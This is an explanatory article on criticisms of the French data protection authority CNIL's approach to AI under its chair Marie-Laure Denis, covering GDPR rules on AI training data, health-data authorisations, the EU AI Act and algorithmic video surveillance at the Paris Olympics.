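# Criticisms of the CNIL's approach to AI under Marie-Laure Denis

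## Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL and its powers over AI

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority, an independent public body that advises on and inspects the use of personal data and penalises misuse. Parliament created it by an act of 6 January 1978. Marie-Laure Denis, a member of the Conseil d'État (the country's highest administrative court), has chaired the CNIL since February 2019 and began a second term in 2024. Under Denis, the CNIL has made artificial intelligence one of its main subjects, and people have criticised its approach from opposite directions. Critics often treat Denis, the CNIL and the European rules it applies as a single target, although their roles differ.

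### What the chair decides

An 18-member board, the College, adopts the CNIL's opinions and recommendations, such as a recommendation on AI training data or an opinion on police cameras. According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), six members come from the high courts, five are outside experts, four are members of parliament, two sit on the Economic, Social and Environmental Council and one comes from the commission on access to government documents. Denis sets the agenda and leads the discussion at the College's weekly meetings, but she is one of its members and does not decide alone.

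She has even less say over penalties, which are decided by a separate panel called the restricted committee. It has five College members and its own president, who cannot be the chair of the CNIL. The committee hears a rapporteur and, last, the organisation under investigation, then decides the penalty and whether to publish it. In some cases its president, or a member the president picks, can rule alone. Denis's role is somewhat like a prosecutor's, because she refers cases to the committee. She can spare a company a fine by not referring its case, but she cannot impose one. She can take milder measures herself, by reminding an organisation of its legal duties or issuing a formal notice, which orders it to comply by a deadline.

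Denis's personal influence is clearest in how the CNIL is organised. Denis (2024), in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, a set of written answers to members of parliament before her second term, counted a new AI department and an economics team among her efforts to broaden the staff's skills. Until then, the CNIL had recruited mainly engineers, digital lawyers and legal assistants. Critics can therefore fairly name Denis in complaints about how the CNIL has equipped itself for AI, but mostly not in complaints about the size of a particular fine.

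### Four kinds of work

At a hearing of the law committee of the lower house of parliament on 17 December 2025, Denis divided the CNIL's activity into advice, inspection and penalties, public information, and anticipation (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025).

The CNIL gives advice by answering questions from companies and public bodies, writing guides and issuing opinions on draft legislation (145 in 2024 and 2025). It also runs a "sandbox", a programme in which its lawyers and engineers work with a few selected projects for six months. Regulatory sandboxes usually relax some rules for participants, but Denis pointed out that the CNIL's relaxes none, because the 1978 act does not allow it.

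Inspectors choose their targets from complaints, the news and a yearly programme of themes. They can visit premises, demand documents, summon people for questioning or examine a service online. Denis told the committee that the CNIL seeks compliance first, though fines over the two years came to more than €535 million. Public information includes a telephone line, teaching material for young people and events outside Paris; Denis also counts complaint handling as part of it. Anticipation includes a digital innovation laboratory that studies new techniques such as deepfakes. Since 2023, three economists have also studied how companies make money from personal data and the economic effect of the CNIL's own choices.

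The CNIL's opinions on draft legislation are not binding. The government must request one on certain bills and decrees and may request one on other texts, and parliament may request one on a bill tabled by its own members. Either may disregard the opinion, since the power to make laws and decrees belongs to them and not to an administrative authority. If they authorise a technology over the CNIL's objections, the CNIL can then only check that its users comply with the new law.

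Denis explained that the 1978 act does not require the government to consult the CNIL on a bill that establishes a new use of data in principle and leaves the details for later, however large the effect on privacy. Her example was a justice law of 20 November 2023, whose provision on remotely switching on electronic devices during criminal investigations never came before the CNIL. She did not want the CNIL to give more opinions overall. She would have preferred somewhat fewer on routine decrees, so that the College had time for guidance, including guidance for the private sector, which the opinions hardly cover.

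The CNIL's advice is easily mistaken for a decision. At the December 2025 hearing, the deputy Éric Pauget complained that the state pays towns to install number-plate readers while the CNIL prevents their use. But the law barred municipal police from using them, and only a new law could change that. Pauget himself had just brought up a bill, due in early 2026, with an article that would give municipal police access to the readers. He said the CNIL had always opposed this change, but the CNIL could only advise on it.

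### How the GDPR reaches AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018, has no chapter on AI. It applies whenever someone collects, stores or otherwise uses personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. In *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale*, an opening statement to a parliamentary inquiry on AI, Denis (2023) therefore presented AI as the latest generation of data-processing algorithms, a continuation of the data processing the CNIL has regulated since 1978.

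Training a model is one point of contact. A company that builds a chatbot copies enormous amounts of text from the internet, and that text is full of names, opinions and pieces of people's lives. The GDPR covers them even if anyone could already read them online. Denis took ChatGPT as her example and described three levels at which an authority has to investigate:

- **The chat window.** Users should know what happens to the text they type, be able to object to its reuse and have access to the data they supplied.
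- **The training data.** The people who appear in it should be able to see, correct and delete their data in practice and, ideally, should know about the use at all.
- **The model.** This is the hard one, because a trained model consists of numerical parameters (175 billion of them in GPT-3, by her figure) and has no entry that someone could look up and amend.

She conceded that correcting data inside a trained model was technically impossible without retraining it, and suggested add-on modules that would correct the model's errors instead. The other rights have more practical effect. Meta tells users that it trains its AI on data from some of its services and offers them a form to object. At the 2025 hearing, Denis attributed this to a power struggle with the company, in which regulators pointed to the 450 million European consumers it stood to lose.

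The law applies again when a finished system analyses people, whatever data was used to build it. A program that ranks job applications uses the applicants' data. Algorithmic video surveillance, software that automatically detects objects, movements or behaviour in camera images, uses the image of everyone who walks past, even when it does not recognise faces. The deputy Paul Molac observed at the same hearing that passers-by have no way to exercise the GDPR's right to object to such cameras. Where police use this software to prevent or investigate crime, a companion EU directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR, and the CNIL supervises that too.

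Anyone who uses personal data also needs a legal basis, and the GDPR lists six. The most familiar is consent, but the important one for AI developers is often legitimate interest. It allows use without consent if whoever uses the data has a lawful aim and needs the data to achieve it, and if people's rights do not outweigh that aim. For example, a company that wants to train a translation tool on posts from a public cooking forum cannot realistically ask everyone who posted. If the posts are innocuous and the company removes user names and lets anyone opt out, it could probably rely on legitimate interest. With posts from a forum for cancer patients, the patients' rights would very likely outweigh the company's interest. This weighing takes judgement, so two authorities could apply the same text more strictly or more leniently.

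Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a police force that wants to run software on its camera images needs a legal text authorising it. This is one reason why arguments about cameras tend to end up in parliament and those about training data with the CNIL.

### The CNIL's work on AI since 2023

The CNIL published a report on the ethics of algorithms in 2017, before Denis arrived, and set out a position on "augmented" cameras in July 2022. Its organised effort on AI began in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, when it created its AI department and published an action plan covering both generative AI and older kinds. That year it devoted its sandbox to AI in public services. It also chose three digital companies for closer support, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing open-source AI resources, and gave tailored advice to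 the suppliers of camera software for the 2024 Olympic Games.

In September 2023 Denis told deputies that the CNIL aimed to publish its doctrine on generative AI before the end of the year. Since 2024 it has released AI guidance sheets in batches, with practical recommendations on how the GDPR applies to building AI systems. The CNIL lists a publication of 22 July 2025 among that year's main events. Its strategic plan for 2025 to 2028, issued in January 2025, made AI one of three priorities, alongside the protection of minors and cybersecurity. A note dated 20 July 2026 discusses AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and what they mean for the GDPR. The CNIL wrote it with France's Council for AI and Digital Technology, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission for Information Technology and Civil Liberties and Council for AI*.

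### The EU AI Act and the CNIL's unconfirmed role

All of this work rests on data protection law. The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies whether or not a system uses personal data. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Règlement européen sur l'IA* explains the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans systems at the highest level, such as real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in public places (with exceptions). It sets duties for high-risk systems, for instance in transport or surgery, and mainly requires transparency for limited-risk systems. The fourth level covers systems with little or no risk. A system that uses personal data must comply with both the Act and the GDPR.

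The Act has applied in stages since 2 February 2025, and its timetable has changed. According to a Sénat report, negotiators hurried through the AI part of the digital omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital law, to postpone some duties that would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026.

Each member state has to name the authorities that enforce the Act at home. Denis had argued since 2023 that the CNIL should have an important role, and a Conseil d'État study of August 2022 had proposed it as the national supervisor. The government chose to divide enforcement among more bodies. At the 2025 hearing, the deputy Guillaume Kasbarian counted about twenty in the plan, and Denis replied that this was normal for product regulation, where medicines and toys also have different regulators.

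In her foreword to the annual report, Denis set out four roles for the CNIL. It keeps its existing role under the GDPR. It would check that nobody uses banned AI systems. As an authority for the protection of fundamental rights, it can raise the alarm about high-risk systems. It would also be the market surveillance authority, which checks products against the rules, for a large share of high-risk AI, including systems used in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement. She added that the executive had assigned these roles subject to parliament's confirmation.

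French law does not appear to have confirmed them. The bill meant to do so would adapt French law to a long list of EU texts, and according to a Sénat report, its digital part served mainly to designate the authorities for new EU regulations, including the one on AI. The Sénat passed the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026 (*Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026). actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reports that it had still not become law when the government filed another bill, with 52 articles, that also covers the AI Act.

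The CNIL's fundamental-rights role is further along, since the CNIL says it was officially designated for it in 2025. Otherwise, its power to order changes or impose fines over AI still comes from data protection law, and existing criticism of its record concerns how it has used that power.

Some critics, from industry, government commissions and parliament, say the CNIL is too cautious for French AI companies to compete. Others say it is too permissive towards algorithmic surveillance of people. They are led by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association that campaigns and litigates against algorithmic video surveillance.

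## The charge that the CNIL holds back French AI companies

The critics' strongest argument concerns health data, where France demands more of researchers than the GDPR does. The main official statement of their case is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024). The government set up the commission in September 2023 under Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its members sat in a personal capacity, but people from companies that need data helped write the report, including Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

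The members thought Europe had been falling behind in technology for several decades, and noted that only ten of the world's hundred largest technology companies by market value were European at the end of 2023. They said the United States was investing twenty times as much in AI as France, or three to four times as much relative to wealth. They blamed France's weakness on the public's lack of engagement with the technology, a collective aversion to risk, and bureaucracy, especially in public research. They did not list the CNIL as a cause, and mentioned it only when discussing access to data, which they thought French AI needed along with funding, computing power and talent.

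The complaint about data is that France has only partly adopted the GDPR's approach. Under the 1978 act, organisations had to declare their use of personal data or ask permission first. The GDPR lets them go ahead, provided they assess the risks themselves and can justify their choices if the authority checks later. The AI Commission objected that research on health data in France often still needs permission in advance. It recommended abolishing these prior authorisations (only "certain" ones, according to its summary) and shortening the CNIL's response times. It also wanted to change the CNIL's mandate.

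Bouverot and Aghion defended the proposal before members of parliament on 26 March 2024, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024). Bouverot wanted to make researchers responsible for complying and to check their work afterwards. She feared that France would otherwise use medical innovations that mostly came from elsewhere. Aghion argued that the GDPR now relies largely on later checks, while the CNIL still works by prior authorisation.

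Blaming the CNIL for the prior authorisation system for health data is a little unfair. A footnote in the AI Commission's own report attributes the system to parliament, which used the leeway the GDPR gives member states to keep or even strengthen it. The CNIL cannot abolish the system, but it does control the standard conditions under which a project needs no authorisation and the time it takes to handle other projects, both of which matter to companies.

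### How an authorisation delays a health project

Suppose a start-up wants to train a model that predicts heart failure from existing hospital and health insurance records. Its project would go through these steps:

1. The company compares the project with the CNIL's reference methodologies, which are standard conditions for common types of research. If the project meets all of them, the company declares this and can start.
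2. If it departs from them on any point, the company has to apply for an authorisation. It sends its file to the state's health data platform, the one-stop shop that the Health Data Hub's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) describes. The CNIL's *Formulaire de demande d’autorisation en santé* (2026) asks applicants to explain, among other things, the project's purpose and why it is in the public interest.
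3. An independent ethics and scientific committee, the CESREES, has one month to give an opinion. As de Fallois explained in *Les formalités applicables aux recherches dans le domaine de la santé* (2022), the CNIL rules only after the committee has given its opinion, so the two reviews cannot run side by side.
4. The CNIL then has two months to decide, and can extend this period.
5. With the authorisation in hand, the company still has to wait for someone to extract the data.

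The legal time limits for the two reviews add up to three months, or five if the CNIL extends its own limit once. That is a long time for a start-up that is paying engineers who cannot yet work on the data. But France Assos Santé (2026), a federation of patients' associations, calls the two reviews a fraction of the total delay, and credits the recent improvement partly to a tripling of the staff who extract data at the national health insurance fund. *Bénéfices et risques de l'utilisation des données de santé*, a list of obstacles to health research, mentions years-long waits for the main national database. If waits are that long, abolishing the CNIL's review would shorten them by only a few months.

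The CNIL is more responsible for another obstacle on that list. Researchers complained that they could not store health data with American tools even though no European cloud was available. Denis told a parliamentary inquiry on 15 April 2026 that the CNIL's College had always wanted a European company to host the national health data platform, which was still on Microsoft's cloud (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). She explained that foreign law could give a foreign state access to the data. Parliament took a similar position after the College did, in a 2024 law on the state's most sensitive projects.

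Companies in the health sector did not all want the same reform. The AI Commission had drawn on an official report about reusing health data, *Fédérer les acteurs de l’écosystème pour libérer l’utilisation secondaire des données* by Marchand-Arvier, Allassonnière and colleagues (2023). Snitem, the medical device makers' association, welcomed that report in its *Trente-sept recommandations « pour une stratégie ambitieuse »* (2024) and said access to health data was still slow and complex. Leem (2024), the drug companies' association, opposed the report's recommendations on the CNIL's role in drafting the methodologies and authorising access.

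Prior authorisation for health research still existed in 2026, although the CNIL revised two of its reference methodologies that May. ANRS's *Updated CNIL reference methodologies* (2026) presents them as simpler and better suited to current practice, for example to studies abroad and remote quality control. Hogan Lovells' *Health Research* describes a significant tightening of the requirements on security and subcontractors. Both could be right, since a methodology can cover more kinds of study and set stricter requirements for each. The two methodologies concern research with human participants, so the start-up in the example would gain little from them.

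All of this affects companies that work with health data. A developer that trains a language model on web pages does not need the CNIL's permission. Any disagreement it has with the CNIL is about how to interpret the GDPR, which is the subject of the AI guidance sheets.

### What companies asked the CNIL to change

Between 10 June and 1 October 2024 the CNIL consulted the public on seven draft sheets. It received 62 contributions, 43 of them from companies, trade bodies and law or consulting firms. The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (June 2025) covers the drafts on legitimate interest and on web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. It groups the arguments without naming who made them.

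In its draft, the CNIL had already accepted developers' main point, that they could rely on legitimate interest to train AI and even to scrape the web for training data. Several contributors welcomed this, and some saw scraping as a matter of competitiveness, since rivals had already done it. Most of the companies' objections concerned the conditions the CNIL attached.

| What contributors asked for | What the CNIL changed | What the CNIL kept |
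|---|---|---|
| Clearer recognition of commercial interests | The final text accepts a commercial interest if it is lawful and the use of data is necessary and proportionate | A purely commercial interest weighs less than one that society shares |
| "Developing a general-purpose model" as a sufficient interest | Developers must at least say whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external | The interest must be specific |
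| No need to consider risks from later use of the model | The text now separates risks of development from risks of use | Developers must consider risks that arise in development, such as bias from unrepresentative data |
| No compulsory filtering before collection, and no immediate deletion of irrelevant data | Developers must avoid some types of site if they cannot filter them, and must respect technical blocks on scraping | Both duties |
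| No limit to data that people have "manifestly made public" | The text now refers to data that anyone can see without an account | The limit remains a recommendation |
| No right to object without giving a reason | The text explains how to apply it | The right remains a recommended safeguard |
| No public register of organisations that scrape | The CNIL suspended the project | Nothing for now |

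The companies therefore got some of what they wanted, mostly where they could show that a measure was impractical. Contributors also objected to publishing detailed sources because this would be difficult and might help attackers extract training data from a model. The CNIL partly changed its approach to transparency in response, according to its separate *Synthèse des contributions* (February 2025).

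The text became stricter on filtering. Developers now have to respect robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that automated programs should not visit, and CAPTCHAs, tests that block such programs. This was a mild addition, because several contributors had themselves named technical blocks among the few exclusions the CNIL could reasonably require. But it leaves a newcomer worse off than a rival that copied the same sites years ago.

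The CNIL was more lenient about sensitive data, such as information on health or religion. The GDPR forbids its use, with some exceptions, but a scraper will almost inevitably collect some. Drawing on a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on search engines, the CNIL said that a developer whose tool is set up not to target sensitive data has duties only within the limits of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The developer must still try to keep such data out, and delete what it does not need once it knows about it. Some contributors replied that the Court had made allowances for search engines because they inform the public, and pointed out that European authorities read the ruling differently, but the CNIL kept its position. A French developer may therefore have an easier time on this point than one elsewhere in the EU.

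Other contributors found the drafts much too lax. Civil society representatives wanted developers to ask for consent, and argued that people who agreed would supply enough data. Several contributors wanted the CNIL to ban scraping, or at least to rule out legitimate interest as its legal basis. Most who raised the point thought people could not reasonably expect their posts to end up in a training set, not least because nobody could have foreseen it before ChatGPT. One association added that developers cannot reliably filter out sensitive data, and should not process personal data from the web on a large scale until they can. The CNIL answered that no legal basis ranks above another and that the lawfulness of scraping depends on the case. It added criteria and examples, but kept its approach.

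Under the CNIL's guidance, the measures a developer must take depend on the case. This is a fair reading of the GDPR, but it is also the part of the guidance that companies have most reason to dislike. Several companies asked which measures were compulsory. The CNIL replied that its additional safeguards were not compulsory in themselves, but that a developer might need some of them for its interest to outweigh people's rights. A large company can pay lawyers to work out which ones it needs, while a small one may do more than the law requires or drop the project. Neither choice would appear in the CNIL's penalty figures.

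### Denis's reply, and whether it answers the charge

By December 2025, critics in parliament had different concerns. At the Assemblée nationale hearing that month, Guillaume Kasbarian asked how France could ensure that regulation let its AI sector grow at least as fast as its neighbours'. He was referring to enforcement of the AI Act and did not accuse the CNIL of anything. His colleague Sophie Ricourt Vaginay asked how the CNIL, in its own doctrine, would keep the protection of rights from slowing innovation, but she was talking about police tools. She also thought the GDPR suited large organisations better than small rural communes.

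Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the AI rules did not yet apply and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 50% for the United States and 40% for China. She added that many people distrust AI, and that suitable regulation would make them more willing to accept it. She also saw no risk at that stage that France would add its own requirements to the AI Act.

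Her point about timing weakens the argument that the AI Act is to blame, although investors can react to a law before it applies. The timing does little to defend the CNIL, because it enforces the GDPR, which by then had been in force for more than seven years.

In 2022, venture capital investors put $2.8 billion into AI in France and $56.8 billion in the United States, according to the AI Commission, which proposed a €10 billion fund to narrow the gap. The commission also pointed to computing power, noting that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together bought 400,000 graphics processors in 2023, while European companies bought a few thousand. In a survey of European generative AI start-ups reproduced in the commission's report, about half apparently named financing as a main challenge and about a quarter named regulation.

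But regulation can be one reason for the shortage of capital. If investors expect a start-up to spend more on lawyers or wait longer for data in Paris than in Boston, they will pay less for a share of it in Paris. The founders would then experience a legal problem as a financing problem, and might well report it that way in a survey. Denis said only that regulation was probably not the sole factor to examine.

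One way to test the GDPR's effect would be to compare investment in Europe and the United States before and after it began to apply in 2018, and see whether the gap widened. According to the AI Commission, venture capital for AI in France rose from $0.6 billion in 2018 to $2.8 billion in 2022, so the GDPR did not stop it from growing, though it might have grown faster without the GDPR. But the commission's members dated Europe's technological decline back several decades, so the GDPR cannot have started it.

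Research on the GDPR's wider economic effects gives the critics some support. The CNIL's economists held an academic event on the subject in May 2025. Denis acknowledged to the Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026 that existing studies generally bring out the GDPR's costs more than its benefits. She accepted that the costs are real and thought they probably weigh less on larger organisations, which would put start-ups at a disadvantage. She also pointed out that some of the costs arise only once, when a company first complies.

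Denis regretted hearing only about costs. Complying with the GDPR forces a company to find out what data it holds and to delete what it does not need. Compliance can also help the company win tenders, and prospective buyers look for it. Her most concrete example was security, where the CNIL estimated that measures such as a second login step for remote access could have prevented 80% of large data breaches. She also has a point about the studies, since economists will find the costs of compliance easier to measure than the breaches it prevents, which do not appear in a company's accounts. But this does not show how large the benefits are.

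Even a solid estimate of the GDPR's cost would be weak evidence about the CNIL's effect, because the regulation applies in all 27 member states. The AI Commission reported that companies had adopted AI more slowly in France than in the United States, the United Kingdom or Scandinavia. But the Scandinavian countries apply the GDPR, and the United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU, so the GDPR alone cannot explain why France is behind them. A stricter French authority might explain part of the gap, and so might scarcer capital or the risk aversion that the commission's members described. To blame the CNIL, one would have to show that French AI companies fared worse than similar companies under other data protection authorities, and the AI Commission did not make that comparison.

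For health data, there is at least partial evidence of an obstacle specific to France, whether parliament or the CNIL created it. Researchers often need a common identifier to link two databases, and *Bénéfices et risques de l’utilisation des données de santé* reports that using the social security number for this is difficult in France but possible in many European countries under the same GDPR.

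### The digital omnibus

If the GDPR is holding French AI companies back, only the EU can change it. Supporters of the EU's digital omnibus justify its changes to the GDPR by the cost of compliance. Denis does not oppose adjusting the regulation in principle, but in December 2025 she warned against taking it apart in response to foreign criticism, as if that would automatically create European champions. She expected weaker rules to strengthen the largest technology companies instead.

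Her main objection, set out in April 2026, is to a proposed new definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace the names on its scans with codes and send the scans to an AI company, but keep the list that links codes to patients. Denis explained that under the current rules, the GDPR applies to the scans for both the hospital and the company. Under the proposal, the scans could count as anonymous for the company if it could not reasonably identify the patients, while remaining personal data for the hospital. The company could then train its model on them without applying the GDPR.

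That would be a relief for developers, which is presumably why they like the idea. Denis argued that it would make the law more complicated, because each company would have to judge its own ability to identify people, and the CNIL could penalise it for judging wrongly. Patients would lose their rights over the data in the meantime, even if the company passed it on to someone who could identify them. The European Commission took the idea from a Court of Justice ruling of 4 September 2025, but in her view the proposal goes further than the ruling.

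The EU's data protection authorities were also worried, and expressed major concerns in a joint opinion in February 2026. Three months later two French senators published *L’omnibus numérique européen* (Morin-Desailly and Daniel, 2026), and in its subtitle they called the omnibus a risk to the protection of citizens' digital rights. The AI Commission had observed in 2024 that technology was making it increasingly easy to re-identify people in anonymised data. A company that correctly judged its scans to be anonymous when it collected them could therefore find a few years later that the GDPR applied to them.

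## The charge that the CNIL is too permissive on algorithmic cameras

La Quadrature du Net wants a ban on algorithmic video surveillance. It also believes that the CNIL makes the technology acceptable by setting conditions for it, and that the CNIL acts too late when police forces and towns use it unlawfully. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, a mayor who wants such cameras could still agree that the CNIL is slow to enforce the law.

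### What the software does

Surveillance cameras record far more than staff can watch. Toulouse has 710 cameras and 43 people to monitor the screens, Jusquiame reported in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2026) for the news site Mediacités. Promoters of algorithmic video surveillance present it as a solution to this shortage of monitoring staff, according to *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion by the CNCDH, France's human rights commission.

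The software picks out people and vehicles in the images, classifies them and follows them from one frame to the next. When it detects a situation chosen in advance, such as an abandoned bag, a person on the ground or a car going the wrong way, it alerts an operator, who looks at the screen and decides what to do.

Similar software can search recordings, so an investigator can ask for every white van that passed a certain junction instead of watching a whole night of footage. French law restricts this less than live analysis.

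### The case for a ban

La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) answered a public consultation on the CNIL's draft position on these cameras. Its political argument is that the software needs many examples of whatever it has to detect, so it becomes best at spotting what is common in the street. Most violence against people happens in private, while loitering, begging and standing around are common in public. The association therefore expects the software to single out people who spend their days outside because they have nowhere else to go, although they are rarely breaking any law. The Paris transport operator RATP had tested a system at Les Halles station to detect people who stood still for more than 300 seconds.

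It makes a stronger argument about scale. Today, following one political opponent around a city takes so many officers that the police can rarely do it. With the software, they could follow anyone from camera to camera with almost no effort, and no judge or authority could check every alert for abuse. More accurate software would make this problem worse.

The association's legal argument is that all software of this kind that analyses footage of people uses biometric data, which French police may use only in cases of "absolute necessity". EU law defines biometric data as data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. The CNIL's draft left out facial recognition and treated other smart cameras as a separate subject. The association replied that a system can identify people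 without knowing their names. To detect that a man is loitering, for example, it has to recognise him from one image to the next. The association quotes European guidelines on video devices, which already treat a system as biometric if it picks out visitors to a shopping centre by their physical features and tracks them.

This argument is convincing for software that follows someone across several cameras. It is less convincing for software that estimates crowd density, although the association says that even counting people requires telling them apart. The association would also count clothes as biometric data, but clothes often don't identify a person, since thousands of people own the same black hoodie.

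If the data is classed as biometric, the police have to prove that nothing less intrusive would work. This necessity test comes from an EU directive, so the French parliament cannot simply waive it. The association thinks the police could never pass the test, so it considers the technology already illegal and wants no new law.

For the same reason, it opposed the CNIL's plan to grade uses by their risk. People would then have to show what harm the cameras do, which is hard with mass surveillance, while the police could point to any recent crime. It also did not trust safeguards such as impact assessments and CNIL inspections. In about ten years of litigation, it had usually won only after the authorities had deployed the system it was challenging. It predicted that companies would take a risk-based framework as a signal to install their systems everywhere.

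### Which uses need a law

The CNIL kept to its approach in its final position of July 2022. It considered that cameras producing anonymous statistics could go ahead without a specific law. The trade site ActuIA gives the example of Cityvision, which counts metro passengers to help them choose emptier trains. The CNIL wanted parliament, however, to decide about live detection by the police.

The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) summarised the rules in December 2024. By then, parliament had authorised one temporary exception, for the Paris Olympics and other large events.

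| Use | Lawful in December 2024? |
|---|---|
| Live detection at events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people | Yes, until 31 March 2025 |
| Live detection by towns of illegal parking, wrong-way driving or gatherings | No, in principle |
| Statistics, for example on pedestrians and bicycles | Yes, if the town informs people sufficiently |
| Searching recordings in a criminal investigation | Yes, by judicial police, if a magistrate authorises it in that case |
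| Searching recordings by town staff | Only when a judicial authority requests it |
| Biometric identification in public places, including facial recognition | No |

The same product can appear in several rows. In 2024 the Paris police used software called Cityvision to detect events around Olympic sites. It makes sense for the CNIL to regulate the use rather than the product, but a town that has lawfully installed such software for statistics may then be able to use it unlawfully just by changing the settings.

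Except for statistical uses, the CNIL requires a law or decree setting aside the right to object wherever passers-by cannot exercise it. La Quadrature du Net thought this right beside the point, since nobody can ask everyone in the street for consent beforehand. In effect, the association treats the impossibility of getting consent as a reason to stop using the cameras rather than to legislate for them.

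Despite their dispute, the CNIL and the association both thought in 2022 that towns could not lawfully use the software to detect offences live. The CNIL had also applied the necessity test strictly in cases that the association cites with approval. In 2019 it objected to facial recognition gates at two secondary schools, and it later warned Valenciennes that the town had not shown why it needed its video analysis. The charge of being too permissive therefore fits the CNIL's advice to parliament better than its reading of the existing law.

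The video surveillance association AN2V (2022) and the digital security industry's ACN (2022) both answered the consultation on the draft. *Réponse à consultation* (2022), from the retail trade body PERIFEM, welcomed the draft as a first step towards greater legal certainty. That partly supports La Quadrature du Net's prediction, because a company that knows the conditions can invest with more confidence.

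Some deputies think the CNIL already hinders the police. Éric Pauget made this complaint about number-plate readers at the Assemblée nationale hearing of December 2025. Denis replied that towns may help pay for readers that serve the interior ministry, provided that municipal police have no access to the data, and that towns may themselves use readers to check paid parking.

### The Olympic experiment

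Parliament authorised live analysis in a law of 19 May 2023, ten months after the CNIL set out its position. Article 10 allowed it at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Each authorisation lasted at most a month, but the prefect could renew it. The law banned facial recognition, sound recording and automated decisions, and required an evaluation. The trials began in April 2024, mostly in metro and railway stations.

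The prefect also had to publish each authorisation. La Quadrature du Net's *Plainte contre un traitement de vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2024) accuses the Paris police prefecture of failing to do so in time. The prefect signed an order on 25 July 2024 authorising the software at eleven sites from the next day, but published it only on the evening of 30 July. For four days, people walking past the cameras had no published authorisation to read or challenge in court. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, had counted the possibility of such a challenge among the safeguards when it upheld the law. La Quadrature du Net asked the CNIL to inspect the prefecture and penalise it.

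At the December 2025 hearing Denis reported about twenty complaints and ten inspections during the Games, some of them about QR codes for access to venues. The CNIL had inspected the interior ministry and public transport operators, and carried out further checks afterwards. It found that the ministry and the operators had complied with the law, kept to the authorised uses and deleted the data. The CNIL did not, then, wait for a scandal before inspecting. But its finding is hard to reconcile with the association's complaint. If the association's dates are right, the prefecture broke the rule on publication. Denis did not mention the case, and may have meant only that nobody had misused the data.

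Élisa Martin, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, pressed Denis on this supervision, asking whether the CNIL had received the quarterly reports it was due and found them reliable. Denis thought it had received some but could not say how many, and promised a written answer. Martin also asked whether the evaluation had been rigorous and multidisciplinary and had included opposing views, as Denis had wanted. Denis confirmed that it was rigorous and multidisciplinary but did not comment on the opposing views. When Martin raised delays in informing the public, Denis conceded only that the information had not always been visible or easy to understand.

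An independent committee, including two people appointed by the CNIL, had carried out the evaluation. The deputy Julien Rancoule summed up its findings as uneven technical performance, a sometimes high number of false alarms and no infringement of the law. Denis put false positives at 50 to 70%, presumably of alerts, for detecting weapons or people falling. The software was more reliable at detecting people in forbidden areas and vehicles going the wrong way.

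La Quadrature du Net had predicted poor results for violence, which it attributed to a shortage of examples. But vehicles going the wrong way are rare too, so a likelier explanation is that they are easier to detect. The software only has to compare their direction with a fixed one, while a weapon may appear as a few dark pixels in someone's hand. Denis added that the heavy police presence at the Games might have made the software less useful than it would be elsewhere.

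Denis acknowledged that the technology carries risks even without facial recognition. She said it makes surveillance permanent and no longer dependent on how many people are watching the screens, which is very close to the association's argument about scale. But she concluded that each use needs its own assessment, and that measuring crowd density causes fewer problems than identifying individuals. This is a good reply to calls for a ban on every use, but it does not address the narrower argument that software aimed at individual behaviour can never be absolutely necessary.

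Denis also said that it was parliament's role to set the framework, with suitable safeguards, and that the CNIL had called for a debate in 2019 and again in 2022. She is right that the decision is parliament's, but La Quadrature du Net objects that by asking for a framework the CNIL suggested that an acceptable one could exist. The Olympic safeguards were real, and the evaluation gave parliament evidence it would not otherwise have had, but parliament did not treat the results as a reason to stop.

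The government proposed extending the experiment to 31 December 2027 in Article 35 of a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics. In *Amendement n° CL22*, Molac and Huwart (2025) proposed deleting the article, arguing that the evaluation was very mixed and that the extension would make mass surveillance commonplace. The law committee rejected this amendment and *Amendement n° CL45*, in which Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025) proposed stopping at the end of 2026. La France insoumise objected, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, that the article would also let more people see the alerts.

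A supporter of the extension told the Assemblée nationale committee that there had been too little time to prepare for the 2024 Games, so a longer trial would show what the technology could do. This is reasonable, but it lets weak results justify continuing just as strong ones can. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026) is dated 3 February, and the Sénat adopted the final text two days later, so the experiment can probably run until the end of 2027.

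Denis had expected a further bill, on everyday security, that might allow the software in towns' control rooms generally. She said the CNIL would look at whether this was necessary and proportionate. A security law known as RIPOST followed in summer 2026, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures.

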